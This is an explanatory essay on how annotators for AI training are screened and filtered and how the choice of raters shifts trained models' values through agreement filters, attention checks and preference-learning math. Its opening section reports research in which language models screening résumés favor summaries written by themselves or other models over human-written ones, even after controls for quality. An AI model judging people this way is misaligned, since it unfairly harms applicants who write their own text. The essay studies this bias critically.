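Applicants now often write their résumés with the same kind of model that reads them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether this gives applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common, removed the short summary at the top of each, and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. They then gave the same model both summaries of each person, in random order, and had it pick the stronger candidate.

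The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B and several versions of Llama 3. They measured self-preference as the percentage of pairs in which a model picked its own summary minus the percentage in which it picked the human one. Eight of the nine scored between 26 and 98 points.

A model might pick its own summary simply because it is better written. Xu and colleagues controlled for this with a regression that compared the two summaries in each pair on length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The five largest models still had a self-preference of 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o had the highest, 82, meaning it would pick its own summary over an equally good human one 91 percent of the time. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had no significant preference. The researchers also paid 18 people to judge pairs of summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3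 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own versions, even where the human judges thought the original was better.

These controls may not be enough, because some of the new summaries contained more facts than the originals. In an example from the paper, the original mentions an outgoing attitude and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4o's version adds a university degree, a second language and work as a teacher and nursing aide. The judging model saw only the summaries and had instructions to consider skills and experience, so it could reasonably have preferred the longer list of qualifications. In a second test, the models only polished the original wording. Self-preference was weaker but persisted in most models, so the added facts probably explain only part of the effect.

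"Self-preference" is also partly a preference for AI writing in general. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over other models' by 12 to 15.5 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. Using almost any good model would therefore help an applicant against people who write their own summaries, even if the applicant doesn't know which model the company uses.

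To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the model's summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

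The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they instructed the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the other, they took a majority vote among the model and two small ones, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The table shows the remaining self-preference in points, after adjusting for quality.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
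| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The instruction reduced self-preference by 17 to 62 percent, and the vote reduced it by 60 to 71 percent. The vote is less impressive than it looks, because even random votes would reduce self-preference. If two coin flips replaced the small models, both would go against the large model, and so overrule it, a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's own summary would then win 0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 70.5 percent of the time, so its self-preference would fall from 82 points to 41. Random votes would also halve any tendency to pick the better candidate. The small models reduced self-preference by more than coin flips would have, but Xu and colleagues didn't report whether the panel still recognized good résumés.

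All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current models. Self-preference was stronger in the larger models, which is some reason to doubt that it disappears as models improve. Xu and colleagues link self-preference to models' ability to recognize their own writing, and earlier research had also found that the two go together.

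### Could a screener shape its own successor?

Self-preference could create a loop in which a model admits people who write the way it does, their work trains the next model, and that model screens the next applicants. Each round could make the pool's writing more uniform. Researchers have evidence for parts of this loop but haven't observed all of it.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues support the claim that a model favors text like its own, at least for résumé summaries and older models. But an AI wrote the favored summaries, and an applicant who passes the screening with one may write nothing like a chatbot on the job. The loop continues only if people who naturally write like the model also have an advantage, which the experiments didn't test, or if the people who pass keep using AI when they work.

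Some annotators use AI for annotation, like the retail expert in Dzieza's feature. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West repeated a text-summarizing task on a crowdwork platform and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. That task was anonymous and low-paid, and suppliers of expert data now forbid AI and monitor screens, so the share on their projects could be lower. It seems plausible that people who use AI for their applications are also more likely to use it for annotation, but these studies didn't follow the same people through both steps.

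Once AI-written answers enter a set of demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning trains the next model to reproduce them. The new model would probably give high marks to the same style when it reads résumés, but this too is an inference, because Xu and colleagues didn't train any models. The style could also spread between developers, since models tend to prefer AI writing in general and a supplier could screen with one developer's model and sell the work to another developer.

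Even if every step works, the effect doesn't automatically grow from one round to the next. Suppose half of all applicants use AI for their résumés and are 60 percent more likely to pass the screen, the highest figure in the simulation. They will make up 62 percent of those who pass. If half of the next group also uses AI and the screen is equally biased, the share will again be 62 percent. It rises only if something carries over between rounds. Training might strengthen the model's preference, or applicants might learn what gets people in. If each new group of applicants used AI as often as the last successful pool, the share would go from 62 to 72 to 80 percent over three rounds.

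Xu and colleagues warn of the second possibility, conjecturing a "lock-in" effect in which a dominant model's style becomes entrenched among applicants. Aka and colleagues note that applicants increasingly draft their résumés with language models, which may make the résumés harder to tell apart. When nearly everyone uses AI, it no longer gives applicants an advantage over each other, and the screen mainly penalizes the few who still write without it.

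A live interview might break the loop, because applicants can't as easily have a chatbot answer for them while software monitors their screen. At micro1, recruiters who saw the interview report picked people with lower résumé scores, so they relied less on the document that applicants can most easily polish. But a language model also rates the interview, and a model that gives its own prose higher scores might also give higher scores to people who talk like a chatbot. Xu and colleagues tested only written summaries, not speech.

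## Filtering annotators by agreement and attention

Suppliers and developers continue to filter annotators after the interview, based on how they do the tasks. They do this mainly to get rid of *spam*, which is work by people who click without reading or repeat one answer to get paid faster.

Spam can reverse a majority verdict. If 55 percent of genuine raters consider an answer harmful, but 15 percent of the whole pool always clicks "safe", the recorded share who consider it harmful drops to 47 percent. Spam distorts rare opinions even more. If 2 percent of genuine raters hold a view and 5 percent of the pool picks yes or no at random, more than half of the yes answers come from the random clickers. A good filter therefore also protects people with minority views, as long as it removes spammers and not genuine raters.

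### Answers fixed in advance

Gold labels are the simplest filter. The developer mixes tasks that have preset answers into each rater's ordinary work, and a program removes raters who score below a cutoff on those tasks.

Short tests often remove raters by chance. A rater who is right 85 percent of the time scores below 8 out of 10 about 18 percent of the time, but below 80 out of 100 only about 7 percent of the time. If a supplier gave the ten-question test every week, more than half of these raters would fail at least once within four weeks.

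The content of the answer key matters as much as its length. Asking raters whether a text contains a phone number tests how careful they are, but asking whether a joke is offensive also tests whether they share the developer's views.

OpenAI used this second kind of question to choose labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and described the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It recruited about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its own researchers. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI aimed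 for 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6, but made the final choice by judgment. This standard seems to have been demanding, since the labelers it hired agreed with each other on only about 73 percent of comparisons in their later work.

OpenAI also asked people who hadn't taken the test, from the same suppliers, to compare the models' answers. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the selected labelers did, which is some evidence that the test didn't select people with unusual preferences. But InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that people who disagreed about politics or offensive jokes could easily have all preferred its answers.

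For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta gave applicants several tests. One required them to match its team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Anthropic reported in 2022 that it spot-checked workers' writing but did not filter workers by agreement. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time. These accounts are several years old, and the public evidence about current practice comes mostly from annotation suppliers, whose rules allow them to remove people for low agreement with other annotators.

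### Agreement with other raters

A developer without an answer key can compare raters with each other. Suppose a group labels 20 comments, and the majority calls four of them offensive because they contain swearing. A careless rater marks all 20 "fine". A careful rater doesn't mind the swearing, but marks four other comments offensive because she recognizes coded insults against her community that the majority thinks are harmless. The careless rater matches the majority on 16 comments, and the careful rater matches it on 12.

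*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The careful rater and the majority each call 20 percent of the comments offensive, so by chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 percent. They agree on only 60 percent, which gives a kappa of −0.25. Anyone who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, so the careless rater still scores higher.

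MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a program that models spam directly, assumes that a rater gives the correct answer with probability θ, called competence, and otherwise picks a label out of habit. It jointly estimates the correct answers, each rater's θ and each rater's habits that best explain the data. With two labels, and with the majority's answers taken as correct, the best estimate of θ is the share of offensive comments a rater flags minus the share of harmless comments they flag, or zero if the difference is negative.

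The table adds a second careful rater, who notices the coded insults but also objects to half of the swearing.

| Rater | Matches the majority | Kappa | θ in MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, always answers "fine" | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, objects only to the coded insults | 60% | −0.25 | 0 |
| Careful, objects to the coded insults and half the swearing | 70% | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A filter that required 75 percent agreement would keep the careless rater and remove both careful ones. Filtering by kappa or MACE would keep the careful rater who partly shares the majority's standard, but would still remove the one whose standard is entirely different.

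CrowdTruth, a third method, scores each rater by multiplying a measure of how closely their answers resemble other raters' by a measure of how closely they match the combined answer to each item. Disagreeing lowers a rater's score less on ambiguous items, where many people disagree. But the method also gives more weight to raters who already have high scores, so raters in a like-minded majority can raise one another's scores.

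### What happens to known spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested these three methods on data in which the spammers were known. They considered 22 datasets but could use only two, partly because researchers tend to delete spammers' answers. In DICES-350, an AI safety dataset, 123 people rated 350 items, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of them as spammers. In the other dataset, 207 workers on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 16 questions about their experiences there, and 40 were marked as spammers.

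The researchers ranked people by each method's score and removed more and more of the lowest scorers. They counted every removed spammer as a success and every removed genuine rater as a mistake, so a filter was better than no filter only if most of the people it removed were spammers. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method was better than no filter at any cutoff. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE were better only when they removed fewer than 10 percent of raters, and CrowdTruth soon became worse than no filter.

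Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average answer to each question with the average among genuine raters. Once a filter had removed more than about 5 percent of raters, the averages moved further from the genuine ones. Five percent of the DICES-350 raters is about six people, so a developer who stayed within this limit would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in the pool. The filters usually narrowed the range of opinion as well, and CrowdTruth narrowed it most.

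The filters failed partly because they are built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out were less random than honest raters, often repeating nearly the same answer. To check this explanation, the researchers added artificial spammers. All three methods were good at finding random clickers, but Kappa and CrowdTruth failed to find spammers who always gave the most common answer. MACE found all of these in DICES-350 but did badly on the Mechanical Turk survey, where most honest answers clustered around the same value, so the spammers looked competent.

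Two datasets are a narrow basis for a general limit of 5 percent. The spam labels also came from other checks, which may have mistaken some honest people for spammers. But the weakness that the artificial spammers exposed follows from how agreement scores work, so it probably affects other subjective tasks too. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as time spent and questions with indisputable answers.

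### Whose answers look wrong

An agreement filter will remove a larger share of raters from groups that disagree with the majority more often. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well different groups agreed with the majority label in a dataset where 1,481 people judged the sentiment of texts. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42, and Black raters had 0.37. Gender and politics made no significant difference.

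The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. If the scores followed a bell curve, a filter that removed everyone below 0.1 would drop about 16 percent of Black raters and 11 percent of White raters. The impact ratio would be 0.94, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but repeated filtering would widen the gap.

Sentiment may also be a mild case. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' race and gender affected their labels in four datasets on toxicity and hate speech, and disagreements were sharper between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious people. Filters can also remove many people who have no obvious group in common. In an emotion dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on whether a text expressed disgust. A developer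 who then settles the remaining disagreements by majority vote also discards labels from many of the dissenters who passed the filter, which can change what a model learns.

Buyers often treat high agreement as a sign of good data, which gives suppliers a reason to remove dissenters. Röttger and colleagues got high agreement with detailed guidelines alone, so *The Consensus Trap* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or their labels. But removing people is probably easier than writing good guidelines, and large removals do happen. For example, more than 350 annotators were dropped from the preference dataset Community Alignment.

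An agreement score calculated after filtering can't show that the filter worked. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that restricting the data to a subset in one case raised agreement between two annotators from 0.38 to 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although neither had changed an answer. The paper concludes that such figures describe the subset and shouldn't replace the original score.

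### Who fails attention checks

Attention checks test whether people read, so differences of opinion don't affect the result. Some tell respondents to pick a particular answer, some include an impossible statement such as "I was born on the 30th of February", and others hide an unusual instruction in a longer text. Most research on who fails them comes from surveys, where people have less reason to read carefully than annotators who could lose their jobs.

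Rettig and Blom, in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, tested 4,026 members of a German panel recruited from the general population. In 2018, the panel's questionnaire included a question about leaving the European Union. The text above it told people to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. The share who did so fell from 79 percent with the shortest version of the text, at 58 words, to 41 percent with the longest, at 347 words.

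Men, people under 29 and people with less education failed more often. The published figures imply that about 66 percent of the most educated respondents passed, compared with 52 percent of the least educated. That is an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for men compared with women was about 0.87.

Even so, removing everyone who failed the check would have changed the sample's makeup only modestly, even though it would have removed 39 percent of respondents. The share of women would have risen from 48.2 to 51.6 percent, and the share with the least education would have fallen from 15.5 to 13.2 percent. If women called an answer harmful 20 percentage points more often than men, the change in the share of women would move the overall result by only 0.7 points. The effect could be larger if inattentive people also differed from attentive people of the same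 sex and education.

Race has been studied mainly in American surveys. Adam Berinsky and colleagues found in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014) that young, Black and male respondents were more likely to fail attention checks. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, ran five studies in which US adults read a short passage on public affairs and answered factual questions about it. Age and race were consistently but modestly related to passing, a weaker pattern than in the 2014 paper, and political views were not consistently related. Earlier studies that Rettig and Blom reviewed also had conflicting results on gender, age and education.

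The type of check may explain some of the conflict. Clicking on a logo requires people to notice one sentence and follow an odd instruction, while a factual question covers a passage they have just been told to read. Most earlier studies also used volunteers or students, who may have been more alike than the German panel. The evidence doesn't support a single estimate of how much attention checks skew a pool, but a supplier could measure its own failure rates by group and shorten its instructions if those rates are high.

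Speed limits can skew a pool in a different direction. Rettig and Blom tried a common rule that flags anyone who spends less than 300 milliseconds per word as inattentive. It flagged 10 percent of the sample even though they had read the text and clicked on the logo. The most educated respondents made up 44 percent of this group but 33 percent of the full sample, probably because they read faster. A supplier that removes people for working quickly may therefore lose some of its best readers.

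Attention checks also let many careless people through. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy et al., Pew Research Center, 2020) found that 84 percent of the respondents it classified as bogus passed an attention check. People who know about these checks can watch for them and ignore everything else.

### Comparing raters with themselves

Another approach is to show raters the same item twice and see whether they give the same answer. A person with unusual views can pass this test as easily as anyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't answer from memory. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

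Raters often contradict their own earlier judgments, even after inattentive responses are removed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers, repeated the comparisons three days later, and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. They did so 74 percent of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". These results exclude 151 of 972 judgments, which the researchers dropped for failed attention checks and other problems. Ghafouri and colleagues also report inconsistency among people who pass attention checks. In one of their examples, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

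A strict cutoff would therefore remove many honest people, some of them by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Even with 20 items, a rater whose true consistency is 68 percent will typically score about 10 points above or below that.

Suppliers can't replace this testing by screening applicants for personal traits. In a study of 97 raters, Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological scores explained almost none of the raters' inconsistency. The study was too small to rule out weak effects, but these would be of little use in choosing whom to hire.

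This also means that a consistency filter should leave a pool's demographics largely unchanged, though it can still change the pool's values. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the other half did. Keeping only the consistent half would raise the average harm score by about 6.6 points, and an audit by race and sex would probably not detect this change.

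Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured inconsistency. They had no exact repeats for these ratings, so they compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random groups of requests. A rater who carefully separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones would give widely varying scores within that theme and look inconsistent, a problem that exact repeats would avoid.

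In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) used a language model to test raters' consistency without having them label any comment twice. They showed the model ten comments that a rater had labeled as offensive or not, had it predict the rater's other labels, and removed raters whose labels it predicted badly. At their preferred cutoff, they kept about 70 percent of raters in one dataset and 55 percent in another, and Democrats were generally the most likely to be kept. The method often flagged different raters than CrowdTruth did. The model predicted each political group's combined labels better after this filter than after a CrowdTruth filter. This is weak evidence of label quality, because removing raters whose labels the model predicts badly will tend to make the remaining labels easier for it to predict.

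The model's limits can also determine which raters are kept. It may predict someone's ratings poorly because it misses a slur or misreads a dialect, rather than because the rater is careless. When the researchers used each of two models to flag the lower-scoring half of raters in the first dataset, about a quarter of the raters flagged by each model were not flagged by the other.

A self-consistency check misses a spammer who always clicks "offensive," because those answers are perfectly consistent. Fleisig and colleagues found that identifiable spammers tend to behave this way. Developers could catch some of them with the mismatched answers that Hosking and colleagues used. They could also give inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether either filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

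## How the choice of raters changes a model's values

A filter or an interview changes who rates a model's answers. Preference-based training can then amplify the effect of that change, because a trained model doesn't give answers in proportion to how often its raters preferred them. Experiments with real raters have found that some differences between groups of raters remain after training, though most are modest.

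### How training enlarges a shift in the pool

Suppose two groups of raters compare two answers, x and y, to the same question. People in group A prefer x 80 percent of the time, and people in group B prefer it 30 percent of the time. A pool with equal numbers from each group prefers x 55 percent of the time. If a screen raises A's share of the pool from 50 to 70 percent, that figure rises to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65 percent.

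The reward model receives only the pooled choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores that fit them best differ by

r_x − r_y = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of choices that went to x and ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is 0.20 for the first pool and 0.62 for the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats such choices as samples from a population's preferences. After a screen, that population consists of the kind of people who pass it.

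The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, but it pays a penalty for departing from the *starting model*, the version that existed before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Training reaches its best balance when shifting a little more probability from y to x would add as much to the penalty as it gains in score. At that point

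odds of x after training = odds of x before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result for reward models and for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on the comparisons without a reward model. The paper reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

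With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the starting model gives x and y equally often, the first pool produces odds of (55/45)^10, or 7.4 to 1, so the trained model gives x about 88 percent of the time. The second pool produces odds of (65/35)^10, or 488 to 1, so the model gives x 99.8 percent of the time and y in only about one reply in 500, although 35 percent of that pool's choices favored y.

| Group A's share of the pool | Pool's preference for x | Model gives x, β = 1 | Model gives x, β = 0.1 | Model gives x, β = 0.01 |
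|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 45% | 12% | Almost never |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 88% | Almost always |
| 70% | 65% | 65% | 99.8% | Almost always |

The same screen can therefore have a large effect on one question and little on another. Screens matter most on questions that divide the pool almost evenly. When β is 0.01, raising A's share from 30 to 50 percent reverses the model's answer, but raising it from 50 to 70 percent changes almost nothing, because the model already gives x nearly every time.

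In the invented interview from the section on selection, raters in the pool chose the more cautious answer 58.5 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, a model trained on those choices would give that answer 97 percent of the time.

These percentages assume that the model chooses between only two answers, everyone supplies the same number of ratings, the reward model matches the pool's choices exactly, and training continues until it reaches the best balance. A real reward model scores millions of answers with one network, so what it learns from one question affects its scores on others. Developers may also stop training early. The calculation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

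### The starting model and the penalty

The starting model can hide or magnify a screen's effect. If it gives x 1 percent of the time, the 55 percent pool raises that to 7 percent and the 65 percent pool to 83 percent. If it never gives x, the odds start at zero and no choice of raters can change them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which a lopsided starting model causes the trained one to stop expressing a minority's view entirely. In its experiments with Llama-2-7B, the reward model's preferences were more even than the starting model's probabilities.

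Removing the KL penalty would make matters worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a model trained without it would always give the highest-scoring answer, however narrow the lead. Slocum and colleagues still blame the penalty for the loss of variety, because a single weight controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. They give variety a separate weight, and when that weight is 1, the model gives each answer about as often as the pool preferred it, apart from the starting model's influence. In the example, the model's rate would go from 55 to 65 percent, so the screen's effect would remain, but at its original size.

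Slocum and colleagues got better results with a setting between this one and the usual one, because text quality fell when the model's output became too varied. They also point out that exaggerating the majority can be useful when disagreement is random error, as much of it probably is in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic published. When raters disagree on a moral question, exaggerating the majority suppresses the minority's view.

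Finished models tend to take one side when people disagree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people judged each dilemma. Where they split about evenly, a model asked the same question 20 times recommended the same action more than 91 percent of the time on average. The researchers told the models to choose one action in each reply, but the models could have chosen different actions in different replies. The result is consistent with the calculation but doesn't confirm it, because the people who judged the dilemmas didn't train the models, and pre-training could also have made the models one-sided.

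### Seven models trained on different groups

The most direct evidence on raters comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, in which Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on ratings from different groups. They gave gender-related prompts to a chatbot that had no safety filter. To get a range of responses, they sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. They then recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, helpfulness, sensitivity and stereotypical bias. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses.

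The groups differed somewhat in their ratings. According to the paper, men found the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, but this figure is a difference in odds. If half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45 percent of the men would. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44 percent higher than White participants', and conservatives' odds were 27 percent higher than liberals'.

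Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven open models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading chatbots. In each comparison, the two groups supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses, with toxicity on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The researchers averaged the differences across the seven models:

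- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.
- Models trained on White raters scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black raters.
- Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

All three differences were statistically significant. The 0.049 gap in emotional awareness between liberals and conservatives means that the judge called about five more responses in every hundred emotionally aware. This gap is more than half the size of the 0.083 gain from training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings. The toxicity gap is relatively smaller, at about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

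Each effect seemed limited to the quality that people had rated. For example, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's didn't significantly change emotional awareness. But the main effects were small, so the experiment could easily have missed even smaller side effects.

### What the group gaps measure

Black and conservative participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. One plausible reason is that people who are satisfied with most responses point out fewer faults for training to correct.

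The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also explain part of the gap. If it scores emotional awareness more as White liberals would, it will give higher scores to models trained on White or liberal raters, even if Black or conservative readers would rate their own group's model just as highly. Ali and colleagues had two experts check 50 of the scores, and they agreed with the judge 85 percent of the time, but this doesn't establish whether the judge agrees equally well with each group. So although the experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changed the models, it only weakly supports the claim that one group's ratings produced a more emotionally aware model.

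Raters within each group also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A model trained on conservatives' ratings reflects an average of ratings that often conflict, and a different sample of conservatives might have given a different average.

The study has limited power to rule out chance as the cause of the gap. Its 138 Black participants supplied about 690 ratings of each quality. All seven models learned from the same people, so the consistency across models doesn't show that another 138 Black raters would produce the same gap. Training models on random groups of the same size would help show how large a gap can arise by chance.

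In another respect, the study may understate the effect of a screen, because it compared demographic groups, whose values overlap a great deal. A screen that admits people who agree with the developer about offensive speech selects for values directly, so it could produce two pools whose values differ much more than those of groups divided by sex or race.

### Rating scales and majority votes

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and combined the ratings. The table compares the effects on toxicity. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a training method in which the model writes several responses and learns from how their scores compare.

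| Lower toxicity with | Than with | Difference | Equal amounts of data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | Men's ratings | 0.035 | Yes |
| A five-point scale | A two-point scale | 0.044 | No, the two-point version left out neutral ratings |
| All ratings | Majority vote | 0.084 | No, 5,475 ratings against 1,761 labels |
| Averaged ratings | Majority vote | 0.071 | Yes, one label per response |
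| DPO | GRPO | 0.139 | Yes |

On toxicity, the training method made about four times as much difference as the sex of the raters.

The paper emphasizes that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did, and concludes that disagreement carries useful information. But the model trained on all the ratings had about three times as much data as the one trained on majority votes. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but that condition also had the least data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of responses, so only about 260 would have remained.

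Averaging the ratings allows a fairer test because it leaves one label per response, as majority voting does. It reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for the majority vote and 0.242 for all the ratings. The amount of data therefore probably explains little of the advantage that using all the ratings has over majority voting, and this test supports the paper's conclusion better than its headline comparison does.

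Majority voting may still have done unusually badly here. With about three raters and five options, a vote often has no winner, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Keeping one rater's answer and discarding the rest reduced toxicity by 0.146, and their majority labels did barely better. Majority voting might do much better with eleven raters and a yes-or-no question.

### Recruiting a broader pool

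Developers who worry about a narrow pool of raters can recruit a wider one. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, often on subjects that mattered to them or that people in their community disagreed about, and rated the replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers matched their UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and balanced the rest of the sample across regions as far as they could. The pool still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

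Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities were to them in a language model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants disagreed about whether a model should share their values, but hardly any objected to accuracy. Changing the raters would probably affect a model's accuracy mainly through what the raters know, and its tone and opinions mainly through what they like.

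However, a questionnaire may be a poor way to choose raters for their values. The importance participants gave a quality in the survey was only weakly related to how they rated models on it after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the models or the task design could be responsible. Whatever the reason, a supplier that admitted people because they said they valued creativity couldn't count on them to reward it.

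Raters who write their own requests also influence which subjects a model learns about. Topics in PRISM varied somewhat with participants' backgrounds, although people of mixed backgrounds raised every topic. Only one person rated the responses to each request, so it is hard to tell whether two groups judged differently or asked about different things.

### Answers that raters never see

Even a perfectly chosen pool of raters can rate only the answers it is shown. Someone who tells a chatbot about a death might want comfort that draws on their faith. If both answers are secular, a religious rater still has to choose one, and their choice will be recorded as a preference for a secular answer.

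In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this could happen. They surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. Three of the answers reflected the two ends and the middle of a range of values, such as from traditional and religious to secular, or from "survival" values (concern with physical and economic security) to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country.

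Language models varied much less than the people surveyed. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41 percent of the people. Developers usually collect comparisons by having a model answer the same request several times. A set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 percent of the time.

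The researchers then tested whether training could overcome this. They took the requests from PRISM and replaced the human raters with GPT-4o, which always had to pick the answer closer to a given value. This is like hiring only, say, religious traditionalists as raters. They trained two Llama models with several methods. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models expressed the value more strongly than the original models only about half the time, as they would by chance. Using PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, didn't solve the problem.

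Zhang and colleagues next asked a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent, and the fine-tuned models now won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o both labeled the data and scored the results, so the exact win rates may be too high. But it did both for every set of answers, so the contrast between them is still convincing.

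A developer could therefore replace all its raters, see almost no change in its model's values, and wrongly conclude that the raters didn't matter. Ali and colleagues probably avoided this problem by having their chatbot write from opposing viewpoints, which gave their raters clearly different answers to judge. A developer that offers its raters four similar answers might see smaller group effects than Ali and colleagues did.

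The team used the new method to build Community Alignment, the dataset from which they dropped more than 350 annotators. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can compare how different people judged the same answers, which they can't do with PRISM.

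### Evidence that demographics matter little

Taubenfeld and colleagues collected more than 23,000 judgments from 550 raters and found that different groups judged their dilemmas in nearly the same way. Men chose the more empathetic action 43 percent of the time and women 41 percent, and Americans and English people both chose it 42 percent of the time. Some gaps were a little larger. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose it 47 percent of the time, compared with 41 or 42 percent in the older groups.

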